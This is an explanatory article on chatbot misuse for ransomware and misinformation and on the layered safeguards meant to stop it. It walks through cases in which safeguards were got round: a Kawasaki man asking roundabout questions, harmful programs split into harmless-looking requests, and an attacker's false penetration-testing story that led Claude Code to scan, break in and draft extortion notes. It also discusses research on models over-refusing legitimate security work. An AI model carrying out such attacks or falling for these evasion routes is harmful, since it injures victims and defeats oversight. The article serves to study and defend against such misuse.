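# Misuse of chatbots to write ransomware and misinformation, and the safeguards meant to prevent it

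## What chatbot misuse is and where the safeguards sit

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a general-purpose language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best known. Software companies can also access the same models through a developer interface and build them into their own products. A model that can draft a cover letter or repair a spreadsheet macro can also draft a fake news report or help write a program that locks a stranger's files. The companies try to prevent this with safeguards, which are measures meant to keep people from using a model for harm. They range from a line of instructions to an identity check.

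Many requests are dual-use, meaning they could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the wording often doesn't show which. Backup software needs code that encrypts every file in a folder, and so does ransomware. A mock news story might be for a media-literacy class or for a propaganda site. Declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and it can do harm too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, overly aggressive safeguards in cybersecurity can hamper the people defending systems.

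### Early warnings

People worried about machine-written news before ChatGPT existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible malicious uses, with misleading news articles at the top. The company then published larger versions one at a time over nine months, which it called staged release, so that people could study each before the next came out. By August, OpenAI had reported a test by researchers at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out some of the samples first, to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% figure reflects both the model's writing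 and human selection.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without rigorously assessing them. It also argued that withholding the model kept independent researchers from studying those risks, while powerful actors could rebuild it anyway. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt it. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence for either side, because GPT-2 often needed several tries to produce a good page, so propagandists may not have found it worth the trouble, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

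ChatGPT was far easier to use. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, and it passed a million users within five days (Qammar, Wang and colleagues, *Chatbots to ChatGPT in a Cybersecurity Space*, 2023). Attention then turned to malicious code. In March 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, published *ChatGPT* (2023), after holding workshops where its specialists explored what criminals could do with the product. Europol pointed to a demonstration from December 2022 in which the security company Check Point used ChatGPT to build a whole chain of infection, from a deceptive email to remote control of the victim's machine. ChatGPT could still produce only basic malicious tools, but people with no technical knowledge could now make them. Users could get round many of the safeguards fairly easily. When the specialists repeated their checks on the newly released GPT-4, which OpenAI presented as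 less likely to answer such requests, every criminal use they had identified still worked, and some of the answers were more advanced.

Europol noted, however, that all of this information was already on the internet. The chatbot put it in order and answered follow-up questions. This kind of contribution is called uplift, the harm a person can do with AI beyond what they could do without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) breaks uplift down into speed, scale and depth. Any estimate of uplift needs a baseline, and for ransomware the baseline is high because criminals could rent nearly everything they needed before chatbots existed.

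### How ransomware earns money

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, usually in Bitcoin, for the key. Most groups also copy the data and threaten to publish it unless the victim pays. This is called data extortion, and it works with or without encryption. Europol's assessment of internet crime, *IOCTA 2026* (2026), reports that the threat of publication has become the main source of pressure, since companies now cope better with losing data than with having it leaked. Kaspersky's *State of ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that some groups have stopped using encryption as ransom payments fall.

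Much of the ransomware trade runs as "ransomware-as-a-service". Developers write the encrypting program and run a platform that may include a tool for customising the program, a website for leaking stolen data, and help with negotiation and money laundering. Affiliates pick the victims, break in, steal the data and set off the encryption. The two sides then split the ransom. Qilin, a dominant brand in 2025, gives its affiliates 80% to 85%, one of the highest shares on offer. Affiliates who can't break in can buy access from an "initial access broker". Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that these brokers took in at least $14 million in 2025, BeInCrypto reported.

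Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Some admit almost anyone as an affiliate, others recruit selectively, and a few closed groups write their own malware and carry out their own attacks. The software can be cheap. Access to the latest version of LockBit, a long-running brand, cost about $500, and leaked code from older families circulates freely. Reliable software is harder to get. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026), the larger brands invest in decryption tools that work because victims pay only if they expect to get their data back.

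So a person who had never written code could already be an affiliate. A chatbot might change who can be a developer and how many victims one affiliate can handle at a time.

Sources differ on how far this misuse has gone. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged AI's contribution to the rise in data theft and ransomware to be limited and probably secondary to other causes, though some attackers would have been unlikely to start without it. In September Anthropic described a set of operations, and in most of them AI had directly carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. The accounts differ partly because Anthropic's came later and partly because it chose the most notable cases on its own service, which are weak evidence of how common such cases are.

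Attacks also differ in what the model does. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 investigation for the security company Bitdefender, sorts them into three types. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware itself, often in bulk. In an AI-assisted attack, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, the model runs the break-in, choosing commands, reading the results and adjusting. This requires either a coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files as well as answer, or a person willing to copy the commands and results back and forth.

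Real cases do not fit these categories neatly, as Baciu concedes. In the case he describes, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a British school. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task, which suggested a person was thinking. After a failed command, though, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command, which suggested a model was writing it. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it could not identify the model or rule out someone copying and pasting. Its conclusion rests on the timing of the commands and some telltale habits in how they were written.

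### Three ways a chatbot can produce a falsehood

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the motive for spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. Discussions of chatbots and fake news tend to conflate three situations that need different remedies.

Sometimes a user asks a sincere question and gets a wrong answer. Europol noted in 2023 that ChatGPT excelled at giving answers that sounded plausible but were often inaccurate. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that such errors have since become less common. These errors are not misuse, and the main remedy is a better-informed model.

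Making a model better informed does not stop it from producing misinformation when the user asks for it. A model that can identify as false the claim that a vaccine causes infertility may still write an article making that claim on request. Prevention then depends on whether the model declines. The harm also depends on what the user does with the text, since many such texts are never shared.

A chatbot may also be used for part of an influence operation, a coordinated and usually concealed effort to manipulate public opinion. People decide on the message, run the websites and fake accounts, and use the model for routine work such as translating an article, shortening a headline, or writing forty comments in different voices. Many of these requests look like ordinary office work when seen individually, so a model could refuse every open request for a false article and still be useful to such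 an operation.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that encrypts every file in a folder. A company can intervene at six points before the user gets a finished answer.

1. The account check comes before the request. The company may know who the user is, or at least what the account has done before, and can limit or block it.
2. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company deploying the model places before the user's message. It can include a safety prompt, text that tells the model to avoid harmful answers.
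3. An input filter, a classifier separate from the main model, checks the request and can block it.
4. The model itself may decline all or part of the request, because its training has taught it to. This is a refusal.
5. An output filter checks the answer.
6. Later review looks back over many conversations, and can end in a warning or a closed account.

The system prompt, the two filters and the refusal are called prompt-level safeguards because each acts on a single request and its answer. The account check and the later review deal with a person or a pattern of behaviour.

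A safeguard at one layer can trigger or change a safeguard at another. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude, several of which run at once during a conversation. If one detects a possible attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. It stops the answer entirely only in a narrow set of cases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

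The account check is harder when people use the chatbot through another company's product, because they are that company's customers. Anthropic suggests that businesses building on Claude require their users to sign up, and offers to trace violations more precisely if the businesses send it a scrambled ID for each user.

Each of these layers can fail. A jailbreak is input written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

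Most of these safeguards are absent when someone runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. The user writes the system prompt, and no company checks the account, filters the answers or reviews the logs. The model may still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that bad actors can disable this by retraining it on harmful examples. Removing dangerous material before training is harder to undo, but it may weaken useful abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models. The safeguards on a closed chatbot may therefore delay someone able and willing to run an open-weight model by about that long.

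### Why code and news differ

Safeguards can judge malicious code by what it does. A filter or a person can assess what a program would do if someone ran it, and can run it on an isolated machine to find out. A program that encrypts files, destroys the backups and leaves a payment demand is hard to mistake for backup software. After the chatbot has answered, security software on the victim's computer can still watch for the same behaviour, no matter who or what wrote the program. The attack that Baciu investigated used techniques that defenders already knew, and one of its central steps was rare enough in normal use that an alert for it would raise few false alarms. Judging code by its behaviour has limits, though, because a request for one harmless-looking component reveals little about the whole program.

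Unlike ransomware, a false article has no behaviour to observe. If two reports on a hospital are identical except that one gives 4 deaths and the other 40, a filter can tell which is false only if it has the correct number from another source, and that number may date from the same morning. Training a model to produce only true statements requires its developer to define truth, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such training can backfire by rewarding deceptions that are harder to detect.

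Detecting machine-written text doesn't identify misinformation, because both chatbots and people write true and false articles. Detection is also difficult. The detector that OpenAI published with GPT-2 caught about 95% of that model's text, which the company judged too low to rely on alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, a website screening a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

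The remaining signs are how many accounts are posting the text and what else the same customer has been asking for. Anthropic's later review summarises individual conversations, then analyses the summaries account by account. Anthropic says this can catch, for example, automated influence operations, which may look like a violation only when the conversations are viewed together.

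## A ransomware kit built by a seller who could not write it unaided

Ransomware gangs have long let people who can't program carry out attacks, but somebody still had to write the software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller who wrote ransomware with Claude's help and who, in the company's judgement, could not have done so without it. The seller, whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004, operated from the UK and had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025.

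The seller offered three packages. The ransomware cost $400, and a fuller kit with a console for managing victims and controlling infected machines cost $800. A tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller described the products as "for educational and research use only" but advertised them on criminal forums.

Anthropic calls the business ransomware-as-a-service, but it made money differently from a brand like Qilin. Qilin's developers take a share of each ransom, so they earn nothing from software that fails. GTG-5004 charged a fixed price, and Anthropic mentions no share of the ransoms, so the seller would have made money even if no buyer managed to extort anyone.

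### How Anthropic judged the seller's skill

Anthropic reports that, without Claude, the seller appeared unable to write the difficult parts of the program, including the encryption, or to fix faults. The product grew in stages as the seller kept directing the model, from a basic encrypting program to a kit with its own control system. Anthropic qualifies its judgement in some places, describing a "seemingly complete dependency", but not in others. It concludes that AI has "effectively removed" the technical barrier to developing ransomware.

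Records of a person's requests show what they asked for more reliably than what they could have done alone. Many professional programmers let a model write most of their code, and they would look dependent on it in such records too. For example, the same Anthropic report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows internals well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code.

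Questions about faults reveal more about a person's skill, because someone who understands a program can usually say roughly where it is going wrong. For another case, in which North Koreans held remote programming jobs under false identities, Anthropic printed simulated examples of beginners' questions, including one about what a smiley face meant. For GTG-5004 it printed only the seller's advertising. Anthropic is probably right that the seller depended on Claude, since it could see how the seller used Claude and distinguished this seller from the more knowledgeable Russian speaker. But an outsider can't check how complete the dependence was.

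Anthropic banned the seller's account and introduced new methods for detecting when users upload, alter or generate malware on its service. It didn't say when it imposed the ban, but the seller's first offer dates from 17 January 2025, about seven months before the report came out. The ban doesn't affect copies that people had already bought.

Anthropic also doesn't mention Claude refusing any requests, which makes the case hard to use as evidence about safeguards. Perhaps Claude refused often and the seller kept rephrasing until it complied, or perhaps it refused almost nothing because each request looked like ordinary programming. More consistent refusals would help in the first situation but do very little in the second. Anthropic's remedy weakly suggests the second, since its new detection methods target malware rather than suspicious wording. The company says more about an extortion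 campaign in the same report, in which the attacker posed as an authorised security tester.

### What the seller and the buyers could have had anyway

Someone who only wanted to attack companies could already rent LockBit for about $500 or use leaked code. Reported ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses in Japan rose by 37% in 2024. In *令和６年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2025), the country's National Police Agency attributed the rise to more attackers using ransomware-as-a-service and did not cite AI as a cause.

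GTG-5004's customers probably gained little from Claude's work. They had one more kit to choose from, at a price close to LockBit's, but they still had to find a way into a victim's network or pay an access broker for one. Among the victims the Japanese police surveyed, more than 80% of infections came through the equipment that lets staff connect from outside the office. The police blame easily guessed passwords and neglected accounts, among other things.

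The seller gained more from Claude, because renting LockBit would only have made them an affiliate and they wanted to be a vendor. Without Claude, they could have hired a programmer or repackaged leaked code. Repackaging would have cost little, but security companies have had years to study the leaked families, and someone who can't fix faults would struggle to change the code enough to get it past antivirus software. Newly written code doesn't have this problem, at least at first. Anthropic stresses that the malware was novel and says it could get past security software, but describes no attack in which it did.

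Anthropic's report also names no victim and gives no sales figures. Uplift is a matter of harm done, so the known uplift in this case is zero. The true figure could be higher, because a victim of a little-known kit may never learn who sold it. Still, Anthropic reports no evidence of use for GTG-5004 comparable to what it had for the Russian-speaking developer. That developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The submissions came from three countries, which Anthropic took as a sign that the malware might be in active use.

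The prices are not conclusive either. The seller's evidence that the product worked included video demonstrations. Ten sales of the most expensive package would have brought in only $12,000.

### The Kawasaki case

More is known about the person behind an earlier case in Japan because it went to court. On 27 May 2024, Tokyo police arrested an unemployed 25-year-old from Kawasaki, a former factory worker with no background in IT. He told them, "I thought I could do anything if I asked AI," according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). He had made the ransomware around 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he said it took him less than six hours.

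Investigators believe the suspect asked several AI systems for the design information he needed to encrypt files and demand a ransom, without saying what it was for, and then combined the answers. According to Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), the indictment describes source code for encrypting particular files and displaying a demand for payment in cryptocurrency.

It's less clear how much the safeguards hindered him. The Japan Times (2024) reported that he learned online how to evade them, and did so by asking many roundabout questions. But prosecutors told the court that he had used an "unofficial version of ChatGPT", and Trend Micro cites press reports that he knew about the protections on the official services and chose services with weaker ones. Both accounts could be true, since he used several systems. If he did most of the work on unofficial services, the case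 is poor evidence about how well OpenAI's refusals worked in 2023, though it does show that one company's safeguards achieve little when the user can go elsewhere.

He may not have needed the unofficial services. The National Police Agency reported in *令和６年上半期におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2024) that its technical analysts had found that ordinary generative AI services could also produce malicious programs.

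The agency describes the program as able to overwrite and destroy the data in files, but the police thought he had failed to obtain another program he needed to put it to practical use, and they knew of no victims. In *日本首例!日媒:25岁男子利用AI制造计算机病毒,被判刑*, a summary of Japanese press coverage of the judgment, Pan (2024) suggests that the man would probably have used it if police hadn't arrested him for something else. This is doubtful, because he had already had the program for about a year when police arrested him in March 2024 for obtaining a SIM card with false identification and then found it. The missing program is a better explanation for why he never used the one he had.

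On 25 October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison. The judge called his motives "selfish" but took his confession and remorse into account. His offence was creating a malicious program, so he could be convicted even though there was no victim. In GTG-5004's case, Anthropic mentions no consequence for the seller other than the ban.

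The defendant said he could not have made the program without generative AI. This is the most direct statement about uplift in either case, though a defendant hoping for leniency has some reason to play down his skill. Even if he was right, AI helped someone with no relevant skill make a program that he apparently couldn't use. Chatbots have improved greatly since March 2023, so his failure is weak evidence of what a similar person could do now.

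Some later Japanese cases involved people who could already program and used chatbots to work faster, unlike the man in Kawasaki, who had used them to gain an ability he lacked. In February 2025 the press reported the arrest of three teenagers who had broken into a mobile phone company's systems with a program of their own, taken out phone lines and resold them. According to Trend Micro, they had used a chatbot to make the work faster and more efficient. The Saudi newspaper Okaz describes a 15-year-old who broke into the servers of Bandai Namco Filmworks. He had written code to cancel users' subscriptions, found it too slow and asked ChatGPT to rework it. In March 2026 the National Police Agency's *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* described crimes that misuse generative AI and other advanced technology as frequent.

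### Harmful work in harmless-looking parts

A request to speed up slow code is ordinary, and so are requests for many of the parts of a malicious program. A user who asks for the parts separately can end up with a program that the chatbot would have refused to write as a whole, even though each answer may have been proper given what the request revealed.

A check on single requests has so much trouble with this because malware authors are vastly outnumbered by honest programmers. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 10,000 ordinary programmers for every malware author, and that a malware author is three times as likely to ask for a certain component. Only about 0.03% of the people asking for it would be writing malware, so blocking the request would turn away more than 3,000 honest users for every criminal.

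Now suppose one account asks for ten different components, each of them three times as likely to interest a malware author. If the requests are independent of one another, each one triples the odds:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 3^{10} \approx 5.9$$

The odds are now about 6 to 1 that this user is writing malware, although no request on its own would justify a probability above 0.03%. Almost all the evidence comes from the combination of requests, so checking each request separately misses it.

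This calculation is too favourable to the company in two ways. First, real requests aren't independent. Someone developing backup software may need many of the same components, so ten requests that all fit such a project should raise the odds by much less. Second, one company may not see all ten requests. The man in Kawasaki used several systems. If a user divides ten requests evenly among five companies, each company sees two, and its odds reach only 9 to 10,000. Reviewing its own records more carefully wouldn't help, because they don't contain the other eight requests.

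But splitting up the work takes some of the skill that the chatbot was supposed to replace, because the user has to know which parts the program needs and how to fit them together. The Kawasaki case may be an example, since the man combined the answers himself and ended up one program short, though it isn't clear from the published accounts what was missing or why he couldn't get it. A chatbot could help with the planning too, but a request for the whole plan reveals more of the user's intent than a request for one part.

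Keeping the parts separate becomes harder if the assembled program doesn't run. A user who can't find the fault will probably have to show the chatbot much of the code, so even a check limited to a single message would have incriminating code to examine. Anthropic's detection of uploaded and altered malware should therefore work best against people like GTG-5004, who, by the company's account, couldn't fix faults alone.

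A more capable developer can assemble and test the pieces offline, so the company has to connect separate requests. Anthropic found the Russian-speaking developer with Clio, a tool that automatically analyses use of its models while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found GTG-5004. Neither method would detect a criminal running an altered open-weight model. Anthropic's report gives no figures for how much malware the new detection catches, or for how often it flags security researchers who upload malware to study it.

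## An extortion campaign run through a coding assistant

Anthropic's August 2025 report also describes an attacker it calls GTG-2002, who used Claude to help break into victims' systems, whereas GTG-5004 used it to write malware for other people to use. Anthropic says GTG-2002's campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting it, and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

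The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It runs each command the model writes and returns the output to the model, so a programmer can leave it to find and fix a bug. The same process works on a stranger's network if the user's computer can reach it. It also reduces the need to know how to make separate pieces work together, a skill the man in Kawasaki may have lacked.

### What Claude did and what the attacker decided

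Claude Code can read a file of standing instructions, which programmers normally use to describe their project. GTG-2002's file contained preferred methods of attack, rules for ranking targets and a cover story that the user was testing network security under official support contracts. Anthropic says the file was only a guide and that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions.

To find victims, Claude built tools that scanned thousands of systems that staff use to connect from outside the office, and sorted the results by country and technology. The attacker had set the priorities but otherwise targeted whichever organisations the scans showed to be vulnerable.

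During the break-ins, the attacker directed Claude in real time as it picked out the important servers, extracted passwords and advised on how to reach more of the network. The attacker also had Claude disguise their tools as legitimate software. When security programs still caught the tools, Claude suggested other approaches.

Claude then extracted and sorted the stolen data, which included bank details, patient records and documents covered by US arms-export rules. Anthropic says Claude made decisions about which data to take. The attacker chose to make money from the data.

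The last stage was extortion. A demand works better if the criminal knows what the victim can afford and what it fears, and learning this can require reading many files. Claude analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes that cited their budgets, their staff numbers and the regulations they might have broken, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it. The attacker placed the notes on the victims' machines. Anthropic doesn't say which of the other plans the attacker pursued, or whether anyone paid.

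Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Claude did have a part in every stage, so this describes the work fairly, but it's misleading about who made the decisions. The attacker chose the crime, supplied the methods and invented the cover story.

### Why a claim of permission is hard to check

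Companies often pay outsiders to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. A tester scans for ways in, collects passwords and moves from machine to machine, much as a criminal does, but with the owner's permission.

A model can't confirm that agreement from inside a conversation, because its input consists of the user's messages, the user's files and the output of commands, and the user controls most of these. A user could supply a contract, but a criminal could forge one. A company could check the user's identity and contracts outside the conversation, before giving the account access to such work.

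Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, also conclude that agents cannot reliably verify authorisation. They propose that an agent inspect the target before deciding whether to help. This could reveal that a system belongs to a hospital, but not whether the hospital agreed to the test. So, regardless of permission, agents would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always help with obvious practice targets. For everything else, the decision would depend on context.

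Such a rule would have covered many of GTG-2002's victims. But hospitals need security testing too, and their own testers would be unable to use the agents. It would also be unclear whether the rule applied to the religious institutions, so the cover story would still matter there.

Jones and colleagues tested eight models on tasks involving the four protected kinds of system. In the realistic version of the test, six of the models refused at most 5% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 refused 62%. Models looked into what they were attacking and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused in this version, but it refused every task in an easier version where the targets were harmless dummies with the addresses of real websites. This suggests that it was judging by appearances. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

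A model could instead treat any claim of permission as suspicious, but this would hurt honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the user's authorisation or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those mentions from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the mentions themselves seem to explain most of the gap. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

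GTG-2002's conversations eventually contained much better evidence than the claim. Penetration testers write reports for their clients and have no reason to estimate what a client's data would sell for on the black market, or to threaten to send it to the client's competitors. By the extortion stage, a reviewer could have rejected the cover story without seeing any contract.

This would have been too late for the first victim, since the attacker already had the data. It might have protected later victims if Anthropic had connected the sessions quickly enough. Anthropic doesn't say how soon it noticed the campaign, in what order the break-ins and demands came, or whether Claude ever objected.

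After discovering the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this type of activity and another detection method for its routine checks. It also shared technical details with partners. It gave no figures for how many attackers these measures catch or how many genuine testers they stop.

### Faster campaigns with less supervision

Similar campaigns continued on Anthropic's service. The company's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several were run by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it. The affiliates used their own tools and methods, but Anthropic considers them part of one overall operation.

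One French-speaking affiliate built an automated system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left inside. Keys from this search and a similar search of public code gave the affiliate access in most of their confirmed breaches. Another affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a third case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

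AI accounts for only part of this scale. A break-in at a provider that holds data for 200 customers exposes all of them, whether or not the attacker uses AI. AI made it quicker to find such a provider and to understand its systems once inside. Anthropic says the operators often may not have understood the networks they were breaking into, and left the details to the model.

Human supervision varied widely across the report's cases. Some criminals used Claude as an engineering assistant for writing malware. A Russian espionage group had it run commands on victims' networks while a person made each decision about targets. In the least supervised cases, groups of agents worked for hours or days with little human input, searching for weaknesses, breaking in and stealing data from several victims at once. Anthropic places the ShinyHunters affiliates in this category. In November 2025 it had described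 a suspected state-sponsored campaign that worked similarly, and by September 2026 it was seeing the approach among every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download ready-made software for coordinating such agents.

Less supervision did not always mean more damage, since several of the most serious break-ins in the report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Even in the more autonomous operations, people were heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

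A ransomware case from July 2026 seems to have gone further. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reports that the security company Sysdig presented an attack called JadePuffer as the first that an AI agent planned and carried out without human direction. But the attack lost the data it encrypted, according to Cawley (2026) in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*, so the victim had little reason to pay.

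### Inferring a model from the victim's side

Anthropic could study its own records of what GTG-2002 had asked for, but investigators working for a victim usually have only the traces left on the victim's machines. Bitdefender was in this position when it investigated the 3AM attack on a group of British schools, which lasted from 10 to 19 September 2026. Coker (2026) reports in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* that the attacker copied 40 finance-related files and encrypted 37 machines.

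The timing evidence comes mostly from one sequence of failed commands on 13 September. The attacker took 49 seconds to change one detail of a command, then 47 seconds to rewrite it completely for a different tool. The rewrite would normally take a person much longer.

An experienced attacker with a file of prepared commands could also send a completely different one within 47 seconds, but Baciu has other evidence that makes this less likely. One command tried to log in to the schools' backup software in a way that didn't match the manufacturer's documentation. Baciu considers this mistake typical of writing from memory. A command prepared and tested in advance would probably not contain it. The attacker's scripts also labelled their own output and came in numbered revisions, as scripts written by a model often do.

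All this makes it likely that a model wrote some of the commands. Bitdefender could not identify the model, which makes it hard to judge whether any safeguards failed. An altered open-weight model may have had none. If the group used a commercial chatbot, its safeguards did fail, and perhaps nobody outside the group knows which company made it.

The clearest sign that a person and a model divided the work came on the last day, when the attacker linked the schools' separate networks so that an account on one could log on to the others. A single wrong setting can stop this from working, and the usual remedy is to read the error and try again. The attacker spread their access across the schools within about three hours. Bitdefender thinks a person set the goals and a model did the repetitive configuration. It also thinks the attack needed no skill or money that the attacker didn't already have,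 and it expects such attacks to become more common in 2027 because dividing the work this way makes economic sense.

### The arrests in South Korea

Police in Seoul announced in October 2026 that they had caught seven people who allegedly stole 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations since September 2025. The victims included hospitals and private academies, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

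*'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026) describes him as a self-taught hacker who had not studied IT but had spent three years from 2019 doing penetration testing for a security company. The article presents the case as showing that anyone can use AI to hack, but he was hardly a beginner.

AI seems to have made him much faster. At first he operated tools for finding weaknesses in websites himself. In late August 2026 he began using generative AI in earnest, combining a coding agent with freely available software that runs penetration tests on its own. About 60 of the roughly 90 victims date from the next 40 days or so, and the other 30 from the preceding year. His rate therefore rose about eighteenfold, from around 2.5 victims a month to 45. Some of this increase may have come from practice or from choosing easier targets, since 박 reports that his attacks became indiscriminate.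 Even so, such a large increase within weeks of changing tools is strong evidence that AI increased the speed and scale of his attacks.

His income did not grow to match. The group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 companies, and only one paid, giving them 300,000 won (about $230). Using AI also didn't protect him from his accomplices' mistakes or the records he left behind. One victim's complaint had started the investigation in June, before he began using AI extensively. Police arrested five accomplices between July and September and a sixth in early October, then identified him by analysing records of the hacking.

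This case is easy to confuse with a series of attacks on South Korean banks that came to light on 30 September. Officials believe the attackers used the same penetration-testing software, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). Commenting on the attacks, President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now made it possible to hack with ease "even without specialized skills". The security company CrowdStrike attributes them to someone who probably speaks Chinese, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Since nobody has publicly identified the attacker, the bank cases can't show how much skill was needed.

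### How much skill an attacker still needs

Anthropic's September 2026 report states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This could mean that one skilled person can now do the work of a team, or that an unskilled person can now do skilled work. Klein made only the first claim when he discussed GTG-2002 in 2025, saying that a single "sophisticated actor" could do what had once taken several.

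The cases mostly support the first claim. The South Korean suspect was a former penetration tester, and the 3AM attackers already had the skills they needed. A Chinese-speaking espionage group in Anthropic's report included two undergraduates at a computing school, one of whom had interned at a security company. GTG-2002 supplied their own attack methods, though Anthropic doesn't say what they had accomplished before using Claude.

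There is some evidence for the second claim too. If the ShinyHunters affiliates could steal from networks they didn't understand, the model was replacing expertise as well as labour. One of them carelessly exposed their own servers and access credentials, a mistake an expert would be unlikely to make. But these people still knew which data was valuable and how to threaten its owners. None of the cases clearly shows a complete beginner running a large campaign. Such beginners may exist but be harder to recognise, because investigators can no longer assume that whoever issued competent commands is skilled.

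Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. The attackers relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and staff who fell for deceptive emails, but they could exploit them faster, and one person could handle more victims. The usual defences still apply, although defenders have less time to react when a break-in takes two or three hours.

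The same report describes one exception, in which a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software. The attack worked on at least four sites. Attacking website software is an old idea, but site owners can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported. Finding and exploiting such flaws used to be specialist work, so this case supports Anthropic's broader claim better than the thefts that relied on stolen passwords.

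Anthropic's economic argument doesn't require attackers to be unskilled. A profit-seeking criminal has reason to attack when

$$pR > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the victim pays, *R* is the payment and *c* is the cost of the attack. Anthropic argues that AI lowers *c* and leaves the potential payment largely unchanged, so targets that were once not worth the effort become worthwhile. The South Korean group's takings came to about $6 for each company it tried to extort. No criminal could hire a skilled team for that, and even an automated attack may have cost more. But an attacker who expects better luck can now try dozens of small organisations cheaply, and those organisations lose their data whether or not the attacker makes a profit. The South Korean victims included 21 golf courses and 12 private academies. About 75 of the 90 or so victims had still not reported a break-in when police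 announced the arrests.

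## Ransomware and open-weight models: a laboratory prototype and a gang's leaked chats

Anthropic could ban GTG-2002 because the attacker was using its service, but someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer has no account to ban. In August 2025, the same month as Anthropic's report, the security company ESET reported finding what appeared to be ransomware built around such a model.

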